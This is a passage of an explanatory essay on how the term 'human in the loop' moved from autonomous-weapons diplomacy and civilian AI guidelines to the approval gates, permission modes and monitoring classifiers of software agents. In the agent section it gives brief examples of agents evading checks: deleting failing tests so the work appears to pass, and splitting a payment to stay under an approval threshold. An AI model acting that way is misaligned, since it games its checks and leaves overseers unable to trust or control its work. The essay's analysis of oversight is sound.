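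The second rule makes up for a lack of human supervision by limiting attacks to targets that need less of it. The ICRC's reason is that some objects are military targets only for a time. A civilian bus can carry soldiers in the morning and return to its normal route before the weapon strikes. A tank remains a military target, so less can go wrong between the last human decision and the explosion.

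### What changed in September 2026

The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from 3 September, records that In den Bosch removed a paragraph over the choice between "shall" and "should". Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing obligations. Austria's delegate regretted the loss of the paragraph, which dealt with manufacturing among other things.

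The new draft also changed the wording on understanding. Under the December text, states were to ensure that people *understand* what the weapons can and cannot do. Under the new draft, they were to ensure only that this *can be understood*. The chair explained that understanding itself is difficult to ensure. A manual that no operator has read might satisfy the new wording but not the old.

The chair moved the paragraphs on the human role to an informal meeting that evening, and the largest changes came on the final day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports, citing the *Washington Post*, that the United States and Russia forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), Xinhua's account of the same report, adds that the deletions included requirements for the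 weapons to work predictably and reliably and for states to consider ethics. The two countries brought about ten lawyers each to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. Several deleted provisions resembled ones in the Pentagon's 2023 directive, so the United States was refusing to accept internationally some of what it already required of its own forces, although it was revising that directive at the time.

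If the deleted review meant checking each target just before a strike, it would have put a human in the loop. That would be an odd requirement for weapons that the same document defines as operating without human intervention, so the review may have meant checking a list of targets before launch.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a commentary by the lawyer Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, quotes the new definition, which covers a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

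The definition depends on what the system *can* do, so a ship's gun with an automatic mode would seem to meet it even while a sailor aims it by hand. Sari is more concerned about networks. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded, for instance, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. Now the components need only operate together. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it and a third device may attack it, and these roles can change from one strike to the next. Sari concludes that people may not be able to determine in advance which combination is the weapon. This is the distributed process Ekelhof described, but with machines in many of the roles where she described people.

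The report keeps a requirement for human control and judgment. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting the following week that the report also specifies how people exercise them. At the same meeting, Russia's delegate agreed that human control is important for complying with the law, but wanted each state to decide on its "specific forms and methods". Under that approach, a state could in principle decide that launching the weapon is sufficient control. Austria complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental last-minute changes by a few delegations, but still wanted negotiations to start from the report. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also wanted negotiations to start from the report.

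### The votes and the veto

On 29 October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, called on the convention's members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. Despite this majority, two of those five were enough to hold up a treaty under the convention's consensus practice.

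The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal changed during the talks. By Thursday evening its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases were gone, and the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

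The instrument has no settled legal status, and any member can veto each later step, including making it binding. Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. A majority could adopt a treaty there with a much stricter definition of human control, but it would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined.

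## European and Singaporean guidelines carry the terms into civilian AI

In 2019, guidelines for civilian AI in Europe and Singapore adopted the loop terms. That same year, governments at the Geneva weapons talks agreed on a principle about "human-machine interaction" that does not mention a loop. The civilian guidelines cover software that might recommend groceries or screen loan applications. Each decision usually matters less than a missile strike, but the software may make thousands a minute, so the drafters had to weigh the burden of human involvement against the harm it would prevent.

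### Society in the loop

At least one route from engineering to this kind of guideline is documented. Rahwan's *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) takes "human in the loop" from research on supervisory control and quotes Sheridan's definition of that field. Rahwan calls Sheridan's supervisor a human *in* the loop, although the same person would be *on* the loop under Human Rights Watch's weapons categories.

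Rahwan also counts people who train software as in the loop. An example is somebody who marks an email as spam after a spam filter misses it. The filter uses this correction to sort later emails, which closes a feedback loop in the engineers' sense, even though the person doesn't approve or veto anything the filter does.

According to Rahwan, a human in the loop of an AI system has two functions. The first is to catch errors. If a typing mistake in an applicant's age leads a credit-scoring system to reject an adult, a clerk may notice the problem from the applicant's photograph. The second is to be someone the public can hold responsible, which gives that person a reason to prevent errors. This might be a drone's operator, in a "tight" loop, or people further from the decision, such as the programmers who spend years developing a driverless car, in a "much slower" one.

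This works if everybody agrees on what the system should do, as pilots and passengers agree that a plane should land safely. But software that drives millions of cars has to balance the safety of passengers against that of pedestrians, and an expert operator has no special authority to decide that. Rahwan therefore proposes putting *society* in the loop by adding a social contract to the human in the loop. People would have to agree on how to trade one value against another, and on who gains and who loses.

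The proposal has all the parts of a feedback loop. The goal is whatever the public expects of the algorithm, as expressed through votes, polls and surveys. (Rahwan and colleagues had collected more than 30 million decisions in a public survey about dilemmas for driverless cars.) New tests would measure how the algorithm behaves, and regulation and industry standards would correct it. Speed limits already work somewhat like this, since regulators weigh drivers' time against accidents and keep adjusting the balance.

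The comparison is weakest when it comes to the goal. A cold room does not change the thermostat's setting, but technology changes what people will accept, as Rahwan illustrates with privacy since the smartphone. If the public gets used to what an algorithm does, the gap between expectation and behaviour closes without anybody correcting the algorithm. It is also unclear what to measure, because engineers can define even "fairness" mathematically in many ways.

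Citizens in this loop do not take part in individual decisions, but they can replace the people in charge. They are in a similar position to the people in Heyns's "wider loop".

Rahwan draws on Sheridan to bring the idea from engineering into governance, but the European and Singaporean drafters may not have learned it from Rahwan. They could just as easily have found the terms in the debate on "killer robots", which Rahwan also mentions.

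### The European definitions

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed by the European Commission, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The first of the seven requirements is human agency and oversight. The guidelines list three ways to provide that oversight, two of which share their names with categories of weapons.

| Term | Human Rights Watch on weapons, 2012 | European expert group, 2019 |
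|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | The weapon can select targets and use force "only with a human command" | "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system" |
| Human on the loop | The weapon acts under the oversight of an operator who can override it | The capability for human intervention "during the design cycle of the system", and monitoring of its operation |
| Human out of the loop | The weapon acts "without any human input or interaction" | No such term |
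| Human in command | No such term | The capability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its effects on society, and to decide when and how to use it |

Under the European definition, a human is in the loop if they can intervene in each decision, even if the system doesn't need their command to act. Suppose a bank's software approves or refuses loans, and a loan officer has ten minutes to object before each decision takes effect. The officer is in the loop under the European definition, even if they never object, but on the loop under the weapons definition.

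The meaning of "on the loop" changed more. The European definition mentions human intervention during design, but only monitoring once the system is running. Staff who set the bank's lending criteria before launch and then watched the monthly approval rates would count as on the loop, even if they never saw an application in time to change the result.

In the European guidelines, "in command" includes the power to override a decision, which was the reason for having a weapons supervisor, and the power not to use a system at all. The bank's directors are in command if they can let the software handle credit cards but not mortgages, or withdraw it altogether. The term gives this authority a useful name without using the word "loop".

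The expert group also wrote that intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". It treated a human in the loop as one option among three, and often a poor one, whereas many weapons campaigners had treated it as the minimum. As a different safeguard, the group said that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. This trade-off seems good for a spam filter but is worse where harm comes from circumstances that nobody thought to test, because a person looking at the individual case may then be the only check.

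The expert group turned the European guidelines into a self-assessment checklist in July 2020. In May 2026, datos.gob.es (2026), a Spanish government portal, still used all three of their terms to explain how people and machines share responsibility.

### Singapore's matrix

Singapore published the first edition of its own guidelines in January 2019, a few months before the European ones, and revised them a year later. The revision, PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), comes from the country's Personal Data Protection Commission and is voluntary. It incorporates feedback from Singapore's participation in the European expert group, so the two efforts were in direct contact. But Singapore's definitions are closer to the weapons categories:

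- With a human *in* the loop, the AI only makes recommendations, and nothing happens without an affirmative action by a person.
- With a human *over* the loop, which PDPC treats as another name for *on* the loop, a person monitors the AI, can adjust its settings while it runs, and can take over if something unexpected happens.
- With a human *out of* the loop, the AI has full control and nobody has the option to override it.

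PDPC's example of a human over the loop is a driver with satellite navigation, who picks one of several routes and can change the settings on the way. The example is awkward because the system only makes recommendations and the car turns only when the driver turns the wheel, which fits PDPC's definition of a human *in* the loop. It works only if the loop is planning the route rather than driving the car.

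To choose among the three, an organisation estimates how probable it is that a decision will harm somebody and how severe the harm would be. Each can be high or low, which gives a matrix of four boxes. PDPC works through the case of an online shop:

1. The shop wants to recommend food products automatically, based on what customers have looked at and bought, because this is more efficient.
2. It defines harm as a recommendation that does not meet the customer's needs.
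3. The severity is low, because customers decide for themselves whether to buy.
4. The probability may be high or low, depending on how good the software is.
5. Because the severity is low, the shop leaves the human out of the loop.
6. It reviews this choice regularly, in case the risks or society's expectations change.

The shop has taken its staff out of the loop that picks the recommendations, but the loop that ends in a purchase still includes a person, because the customer chooses what to buy. The third step depends on that choice.

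The result also depends on how the shop defines harm. Suppose a customer has told the shop about a peanut allergy, but the software recommends a sauce with peanuts and the customer trusts the recommendation without reading the label. If the shop counts an allergic reaction as harm, the severity is high and the case moves to another box. PDPC does not assign one of the three approaches to each box, so the shop would have to choose one itself. Having an employee check every recommendation would be slow and expensive. A rule that hides peanut products from that customer would probably work better than any of the three approaches.

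Probability is also hard to judge. If one recommendation in 100,000 is dangerous, a shop that makes a million recommendations a day will make ten dangerous ones. PDPC acknowledges a related problem, that some risks appear only at group level. For instance, if many investors follow the same stock-picking algorithm, the whole market may become more volatile.

The ride-hailing company Grab also left the human out of the loop, partly because its software makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute. If a person took ten seconds to check each one, Grab would need more than 800 people checking at any given moment. The checks would also achieve little, because a poor allocation seldom endangers anybody.

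For Grab, feasibility and low severity supported the same choice, but the two factors can conflict. A driverless vehicle can kill people, yet PDPC notes that a human in the loop would be impractical there. For safety-critical systems, it recommends that a person be able to take control and have enough information to make meaningful decisions. Where human control is not possible, it recommends a way to shut the system down safely.

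Suade Labs, whose software helps banks comply with regulations, puts people both in and over the loop in one product. A person is in the loop when the software gives advice, because interpreting it takes expertise and wrong advice could be costly. A person is over the loop when Suade tunes the model, because some customers prefer false alarms to missed problems and others prefer the opposite. This tuning resembles the European "on the loop", which includes intervention during design. Computer Weekly reports that DBS, a Singaporean bank, chose a human over the loop for a model that detects money laundering, which let the model classify transactions by itself. Here "over the loop" has its more familiar sense of supervising a system while it operates.

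### What the AI Act requires instead

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, then made human oversight a legal duty. Its *Article 14* requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The article doesn't use any of the loop terms, although the European Commission's experts had defined them five years earlier. It also lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do. The second column below applies the list to a company that uses software to rank job applicants.

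| The overseer must be able to | For example |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it | Know that it handles unusual careers badly, and notice if it starts to reject everybody over 50 |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | Remember how easy it is to accept a ranking without reading the applications |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 80 is a percentage, a rank or something else |
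| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Interview the applicant in 200th place |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halt it before it sends out rejections |

Although the labels are gone, the fourth ability closely resembles the expert group's "human in command", down to the phrase "in any particular situation". The fifth is much like being on the loop in the weapons sense.

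The list is also easier to check than a label. A recruiter who must approve every rejection is in the loop by any of the definitions above, but if the recruiter doesn't understand the scores, the company can see from the list which ability is missing.

It is less clear how much of each ability is enough. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and overseers need the five abilities only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is similarly unspecific. Awareness of automation bias may also achieve little by itself. A warning might not have stopped the people who accepted a wrong diagnosis in Manzey and colleagues' experiment.

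Article 14 does require a human in the loop in the strict sense in one case, though it doesn't use the phrase. If a system identifies somebody remotely from biometric data, such as an image of their face, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this rule for policing, border control, migration and asylum where applying it would be disproportionate, and these areas include many of the situations where a false match would do the most damage.

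None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment of 8 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, the date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI covered by existing EU product laws, such as those on medical devices and machinery.

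### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) announced separate guidelines for software agents in Davos on 22 January 2026. Its *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as building on the 2020 framework. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which also acts as Singapore's data protection commission, published the May 2026 version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

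IMDA kept only "human-in-the-loop" from the three loop terms in the 2020 framework and replaced the other two with descriptions of four ways for a person and an agent to divide the work. The last column applies the weapons definitions. The Australian Government's *Key terms* for AI agents, by contrast, defines both "in" and "on" the loop.

| IMDA's description | What the person does | Position in the older terms |
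|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | In the loop |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, and can take over or pause the agent at any time | In the loop at those steps, on the loop between them |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, or steps in after failures | In the loop at those steps, otherwise unclear |
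| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may audit the actions afterwards | On the loop if able to stop the agent in time, otherwise out of it |

The two middle rows are hard to describe in the older terms because the person's position changes during a single task. An agent that pays invoices might read emails and match them to orders without approval, then wait for a person to approve any payment over 1,000 dollars. A human is then in the loop only for the larger payments.

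Like the European experts, IMDA considers it impractical for people to watch everything. It recommends requiring approval at selected points, such as before an agent deletes data permanently or when it picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. If the approval system fails or the supervisor is unreachable, the default should be to deny the agent permission, as at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

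Organisations should now use probability and severity first to decide whether a job is suitable for an agent at all, and then to limit which tools and data the agent can reach. Choosing the human's position in relation to the loop is no longer the main use of these two factors. For example, an agent with no access to the payment system cannot make a wrong payment, even if nobody is monitoring it.

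The companies in IMDA's case studies involve people at different points. Dayos, which automates office work, sorts its own IT requests into three groups. For about 60 percent of them, such as password resets, the agent proposes a solution and the employee who asked for help confirms it or objects. For another 30 percent, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes. Dayos calls the first group "fully automated", with no human engineer in the loop, although the employee still confirms each solution. The employee can tell whether a new password works, but may not notice if the agent has also granted access to the wrong files. A reviewer audits a sample of these cases every two weeks, by which time the employee may have had that access for days.

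At Stability Solutions, a data company, employees check messages from outsiders before they reach a public-facing agent called Howard, looking for attempts to manipulate the agent or extract secrets. This puts a person in the path of the information, but that person controls only what the agent reads, not what it does next.

IMDA also wants organisations to check whether their human in the loop has any effect. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, and how long they take over each one. A low override rate or a very short response time may be a sign of rubber-stamping.

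Neither number means much by itself. Reviewers who reject 1 percent of an agent's proposed payments may be catching every mistake if 1 percent are wrong, but they are missing at least four out of five if 5 percent are wrong. To tell which is happening, the company needs a separate count of the errors, for example from a thorough audit of approved payments.

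## Software agents: the loop becomes the program's own cycle of actions

IMDA advises making agents wait for approval at selected points, which implies that they run by themselves between those points. They can do this because of what programmers call the agent loop, in which a model picks an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model without anyone having to be present. In the manuals for agent software, "human in the loop" usually means a pause that a developer adds to this loop.

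### A coding agent at work

Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, illustrates the loop with a small repair job for its coding agent, Claude Code. A programmer asks the agent to fix the failing tests for a file of login code. (Tests are short programs that check whether other code does what it should.) The job takes four passes:

1. The model asks to run the tests. The surrounding program runs them and sends back the result, three failures.
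2. The model asks to read the file and its tests, and receives their text.
3. The model asks for a change to the file and for another test run. All three tests pass.
4. The model writes that it has fixed the bug and asks for nothing further, which ends the loop.

The model only produces text. The surrounding program runs the commands, opens the files and adds each result to the text that the model receives next. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The cycle repeats until the model stops requesting actions and writes a message to the user.

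This is a feedback loop like the thermostat's. Passing tests are the goal, the test run is the measurement, the three failures are the error and the edit is the correction. In 1965, Pedelty would have classed it among closed-loop systems "without a human in the loop". The programmer sets the goal and reads the final message, much as SUPERMAN's operator chose a nut and pressed a button.

Unlike a thermostat, which cannot change its own thermometer, a coding agent can often change the tests that check its work. If the agent deleted the three failing tests, the remaining tests would pass and the loop would end with the login bug still in place.

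The goal can also get lost in a long session. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a session gets too long, Claude Code replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that the summary may leave out specific instructions from early in the session, and advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the program sends again with every request. A programmer who types "don't touch the payment code" at the start and then leaves to do something else may be relying on an instruction that the model no longer receives.

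Developers can set a cap in advance on the number of passes through the loop or the money the agent may spend. With a cap of two passes, the agent in the example would have stopped before making its edit. Like the time limits in the UN's draft text on weapons, a cap restricts what can happen while nobody is watching.

### AutoGen's three settings

AutoGen, a toolkit that Microsoft released in 2023, lets developers build agents that work by sending each other messages. Its tutorial describes a "human-in-the-loop component" that sits in front of an agent's automatic replies. Each incoming message reaches this component first, and a setting determines whether the program asks a person to answer:

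- **NEVER:** The program never asks.
- **TERMINATE:** The program asks only when it reaches a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of automatic replies. This is the default.
- **ALWAYS:** The program asks every time, and the person can answer, let the automatic reply go ahead or end the conversation.

AG2, an offshoot of the project, keeps a copy of the tutorial that uses a guessing game as its example. One agent has the number 53 and tells another whether each guess is too high or too low. On their own, the agents finish in seven guesses. When a person takes over the guessing in ALWAYS mode, they guess 10, 79 and 76, then give up.

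That person is in the loop in the engineers' original sense. They receive the error and return a correction, and the game stops if they leave the keyboard. In the TERMINATE version, the agent with the number may not give two automatic replies in a row, so the person supplies every second answer, but they don't approve anything in either version.

### How an approval gate works

Later toolkits attached the pause to a specific action. The company LangChain offers one called LangGraph, and OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* documents a similar feature in OpenAI's own toolkit. Take again the agent that needs a person's approval for payments over 1,000 dollars. Its approval gate works roughly like this:

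1. The model requests a payment of 1,250 dollars to a supplier.
2. The program checks its rules and holds the payment back.
3. It saves the agent's state, including the work so far and the pending request, so that it can find the same run again later.
4. An employee sees the request, with details such as the supplier and the amount.
5. The employee approves or rejects it. In LangGraph, a developer can also let the employee edit it, for example to correct the amount.
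6. The program loads the saved state and continues the same run with the employee's answer.
7. If the answer was yes, the payment goes out and the model receives the result. If it was no, nothing goes out, and the model can be told why.

This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because nothing happens until somebody answers. LangGraph waits indefinitely. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, offers gates that can stay closed for months or longer. The agent doesn't have to keep running during that time, because a paused agent can exist only as a record in a database.

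Restarting an agent is harder than pausing it. When LangGraph resumes, it reruns the current step from the beginning instead of continuing from the line where it stopped. If the step first emails the supplier that a payment is on its way and then asks an employee for approval, the supplier gets the email twice, even if the employee says no. LangChain therefore tells developers to put such actions after the pause, or to make sure that repeating them does no harm.

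The supplier may also cancel the order during the pause, while the saved state still reflects the day the agent stopped. LangChain advises developers to have the program recheck prices, stock and policies after a long wait. Otherwise the employee may approve an action based on outdated information, just as the targeting work on Ekelhof's arms depot was out of date once the school bus broke down.

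A refusal does not necessarily stop the agent either. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, the model typically tries a different approach after a refusal or reports that it could not proceed. The invoice agent could instead make two payments of 625 dollars, neither of which would reach the gate.

The employee sees only what the developer chose to display. If the agent took the supplier's bank details from a fraudulent email, the employee has no reason to refuse a request that shows a familiar name and a plausible amount. The employee knows more than the operator who fires when a light comes on, but perhaps not enough to catch the fraud.

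### Who answers the request

OpenAI's guide calls approvals "the human-in-the-loop path for tool calls", where a tool call is the model's request for an action. But the guide also says that "a person or policy" can give the approval, and a policy may be a few lines of code. In the guide's sample program, an agent makes a tool call to cancel a customer's order. The program prints that the request requires approval, and its next line approves it without involving a person. That line is presumably a placeholder for asking an employee, but the program would still run if the developer forgot to replace it.

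An approval can also cover more than one action. By default, OpenAI's toolkit applies an approval to a single tool call, but a developer can extend it to every later call to the same tool in that run. Approving one payment would then approve all later payments in the run. Diplomats likewise disagree about how many attacks a commander's single order may authorise.

*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes moving approvals out of individual agents and into a shared service. The service would determine when to involve a person, whom to ask, what to ask for and which channel to use, such as email or text message. A company could then change its approval threshold once instead of in every agent. Here too, the answer that restarts an agent can come from a "human or automated evaluation".

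| Source | What "human in the loop" refers to | Who or what can answer |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | A component that can ask a person to reply in an agent's place | A person |
| LangChain | A pause for outside input | Anything that sends the program a reply |
| OpenAI | Approval of a tool call | A person or a policy |
| Cheng and Cheng | An AI that makes the decisions, with people stepping in selectively | A person or an automated check |

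Cheng and Cheng's definition of "human in the loop" conflicts with the one in Singapore's 2020 framework, where the AI only recommends and a person has to act. Cheng and Cheng call that arrangement "AI in the loop", and their "human in the loop" even includes people who only monitor or audit an agent.

They also suggest that if people repeatedly approve similar actions, the company might safely automate those decisions. But the approval record, like IMDA's override rates, does not show whether people read the requests. A company that followed the suggestion without checking for errors could remove an approval gate because people had been approving requests without reading them.

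### From approving to monitoring

Claude Code has a *permission mode*, which sets what the agent may do without asking. According to Anthropic, in Manual mode the agent stops before most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network. Another mode lets it edit files in the working folder without asking. In plan mode, it investigates and proposes changes but normally cannot make them until the user approves the plan. The bypassPermissions mode removes nearly all the checks.

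Manual mode puts a human in the loop in the strict sense. The bypassPermissions setting alone doesn't determine the label, because the user might be watching every command, ready to interrupt (on the loop), or not watching at all (out of the loop).

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some evidence of how people used Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026, when it still asked before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran roughly 20 percent of sessions with full automatic approval, and the share rose to over 40 percent among users with 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 percent of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced users. A turn in this study is everything the agent does between starting work and stopping, which may include many passes through the agent loop.

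Anthropic concludes that people oversee agents differently as they gain experience. Beginners check each action before it runs and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

The figures fit that account, but other explanations could contribute. Anthropic acknowledges that some users may have been changing a default they disliked, and that experienced users may take on harder tasks. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start, since those who were uncomfortable with the agent could have stopped using it. An interruption shows that somebody was paying attention, but about 91 percent of experienced users' turns had none, and the data cannot distinguish a user who watched those turns and was satisfied from one who wasn't watching.

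Not every interruption catches a mistake. Users most often interrupted, in 32 percent of cases, to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

The longer an agent works, the more demanding it is to monitor. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, short enough for a person to watch in full. But the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

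Claude Code also brought people in by itself, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it. In 35 percent of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, which is level 2 or 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. In 11 percent it asked for approval or confirmation, which is level 5. A single session can therefore move up and down the scale, partly at the model's initiative. These stops help only if the model recognises when it is unsure, and Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

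Anthropic examined 998,481 individual tool calls made by agents that other companies had built on Claude. About 73 percent appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way". Some form of human involvement was present in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex. Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected a human where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower.

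Anthropic therefore argues that rules should not require a person to approve every action, and should focus instead on whether people can monitor agents and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from that approach, but its later data do suggest that approving every action achieves less than one might hope.

In March 2026 the company introduced auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) presented it as a safer alternative to skipping the checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on individual and team plans would start in this mode from 14 August. In October the company said auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

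The August announcement reports that users approved 97 percent of permission requests but rejected 39 percent of plans. These figures don't measure the same kind of vigilance, because most of the individual commands were probably harmless and rejecting a plan may just mean asking for a better one. Still, a plan gives users something to discuss, unlike repeated requests to run individual commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions, a mode that skips such requests.

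To find out how many mistakes people miss, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing at stake, so people may do better on real projects, but they would have to do far better to match the classifier.

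In *Running auto mode in production*, another Anthropic article, Vorwerck (2026) says that reviewing every command "keeps a human in the loop" but becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. In auto mode, the person becomes a backup. Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

The new default also changes how people learn. The experienced users in the February study had mostly started by approving actions one at a time, while newcomers now start by watching. In Kessel and Wickens's experiment, students who had steered first became better monitors than those who had only monitored. Approving actions is very different from steering, so beginners may not be losing much practice, but nobody seems to have tested this on coding agents.

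Agents are also unusually easy to monitor in software work, because people can test the result before they release it. Interviews in riskier fields give a more varied picture. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields from banking and insurance to defence and aviation. They chose people for variety and depth of experience, so the answers do not show how common each view is.

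An engineering lead at a retail bank described a policy of keeping humans in the loop, in which a user approves the AI's suggestions. A development lead in airline crew planning relied more on measuring outcomes. He or she found AI most valuable in recovering from disruptions, where feedback arrives in seconds, and least valuable in monthly planning, where it takes weeks. A consultant on undersea vehicles, the successors to the MIT group's robots, recalled engineers who gave one of these vehicles more autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. After its third obstacle, the $5 million vehicle went off course and triggered its automatic kill switch.

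Bosch and colleagues treat human oversight as one of eight dimensions on which organisations differ, and do not assume that a higher level is better. In their model, oversight, testing and containment should fit the authority the AI has.

### Two meanings of "on the loop"

By the standards of weapons policy or Singapore's 2020 framework, the experienced users in Anthropic's study would be on the loop. Anthropic describes their behaviour in detail but never uses the phrase. Some software developers have meanwhile adopted a different meaning for it.

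Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, starts from two loops. In the "why loop", people turn ideas into working software, see how it does and revise their ideas. The "how loop" builds the software, and contains smaller loops down to the one in which an agent writes and tests code. Morris, who works for the consultancy Thoughtworks, then distinguishes three places for people:

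- **Outside the loop:** They say what they want and judge the finished software, and leave the how loop to the agents.
- **In the loop:** They act as gatekeepers in the innermost loop, for instance by inspecting every line of code.
- **On the loop:** They build and maintain the specifications, quality checks and guidance that steer the agents. Morris calls this collection the *harness*.

If an agent writes code that copies customers' email addresses into a log file, a person *in* Morris's loop deletes the line or tells the agent to. A person *on* the loop adds a test that fails whenever an email address turns up in a log, so that the agent will find and fix such lines itself in future. Under the weapons definition, a person on the loop would instead notice what the agent was doing and stop it.

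In control terms, Morris's person works on the goal and the measuring instrument. They can do this between runs, when there is no agent to watch and no need to react in time. This is closer to the European guidelines of 2019, which counted intervention during a system's design as part of being on the loop. A technician who updated the Harpy's library of radar signals would be on the loop in Morris's sense, even if nobody could call the drone back.

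For routine code this is a sensible use of people's time, since one good test can prevent the same fault in thousands of later changes. But somebody has to find the fault before anyone can write the test. If nobody inspects the code, the first person to notice the email addresses may be a customer or an attacker. Morris also expects that agents will start recommending improvements to the harness, and that people will eventually let some recommendations take effect automatically. Morris concedes that at some point this might look a lot like humans out of the loop.

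Other writers divide the same work differently. Osmani (2026), in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, wants "humans in the loop upfront" to decide what the product is for, how the system should be designed and how good the code has to be. Morris counts setting that standard for the code as part of being *on* the loop. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes an ordinary session as a manual loop that the user directs by checking the work and writing the next prompt. The user carries the feedback from one turn to the next, as the pilot did between compass and rudder.

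"The loop" can also mean any of several loops. *Three Key Loops for Building Great Software* describes an agent's coding loop that takes minutes, a developer's feedback loop that takes hours and an external feedback loop that takes days. A person can be absent from the fastest loop and still work in the others, as with the nested loops in drone control.

### Borrowed words or similar words

The AutoGen, LangChain and OpenAI documentation uses "human in the loop" as an established term without citing a source, which is normal for manuals. Morris introduces "on the loop" with "Let's call this" and mentions neither control engineering nor the military. Anthropic's study of autonomy cites recent research on AI agents, including a 2025 scale that runs from user as operator to user as observer, but does not cite Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale.

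Cheng and Cheng come closest to giving a history. They place "human in the loop" in machine learning, where it covers people who label data or whose feedback helps train a model. They take their contrast with "AI in the loop" from work by Natarajan and colleagues. Machine learning is the most likely route for the phrase into agent software, because the same companies and programmers work on both. Rahwan borrowed from supervisory control in 2017, so an indirect link to engineering is plausible, but none of these tools' manuals documents one.

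One recent term, the "middle loop", looks more like a reinvention. The blog Cheezy World quotes a report from a software industry retreat that describes this loop as "supervisory engineering work", meaning directing, evaluating and fixing what agents produce. According to the report, nobody in the industry had yet named it, but the MIT group had described much the same work as supervisory control more than four decades earlier.

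The word "loop" also has a separate history in programming, where it means any block of instructions that a computer repeats. A program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 contains a loop but no feedback. The agent loop is a loop in the programming sense, and it is also a feedback loop in the control engineering sense because each result influences the next action. Programmers could have arrived at the name without borrowing it from control engineering.

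## The 2026 disputes over language models in military use

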